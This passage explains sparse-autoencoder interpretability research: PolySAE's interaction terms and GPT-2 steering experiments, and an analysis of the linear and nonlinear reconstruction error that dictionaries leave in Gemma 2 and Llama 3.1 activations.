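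The strength of an interaction between two atoms was almost unrelated to how often they were active together (correlation 0.06), whereas the covariance of ordinary atoms' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with that frequency. The comparison is uneven because covariance measures activity, while interaction strength comes from the decoder's weights. Still, the low correlation suggests that the product terms capture more than which atoms co-occur.

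Koromilas and colleagues also used pairs of atoms to steer GPT-2. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". In 21 of 27 such combinations, PolySAE's directions raised the intended word in the model's predictions more than an ordinary autoencoder's did. The researchers present this as evidence that the learned interactions have causal effects, but the experiment added only the two atoms' separate directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, and left out bᵢⱼ, the vector for their interaction. The result shows that PolySAE learned better single atoms for this purpose. Steering with bᵢⱼ itself would test the interactions more directly.

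### What dictionaries leave unexplained

Every dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained, and that part could contain representations that do not fit a list of directions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error, the activation x minus its reconstruction x̂, in autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They split it into a part that a linear function of the activations could predict and the rest, which they call nonlinear error.

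The linear function explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. In the middle layers, the part it explained shrank as dictionaries grew, presumably because larger dictionaries include features that smaller ones lack. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across dictionary sizes when the number of active atoms was about the same. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, adding atoms will not remove the nonlinear error.

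Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the nonlinear error. These autoencoders reconstructed it less well than the linear part, and their atoms were harder to interpret, which suggests that the nonlinear error is not just a collection of features that the original dictionary lacks atoms for. The nonlinear error also accounts for a share of the damage to the model's predictions that is proportional to the error's size.

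This error does not measure holistic representation. It is nonlinear in the activations, but an autoencoder can produce such an error even when the network's features simply add up. Suppose one feature has its own direction, and the autoencoder sets that feature's atom to zero whenever the feature's value is below 1. A value of 0.5 then leaves an error of 0.5, while values of 0 and 2 leave none. No linear function fits all three cases, although the network represents the feature with a single direction.

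Engels and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear error. Choosing the atoms' activations with a slower, more careful procedure helped only slightly, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause. Predicting the error from the outputs of autoencoders on earlier parts of the network helped more. Atoms in earlier layers can therefore supply at least some of what a dictionary misses in a later one, and a researcher who examined each layer separately would overlook this.
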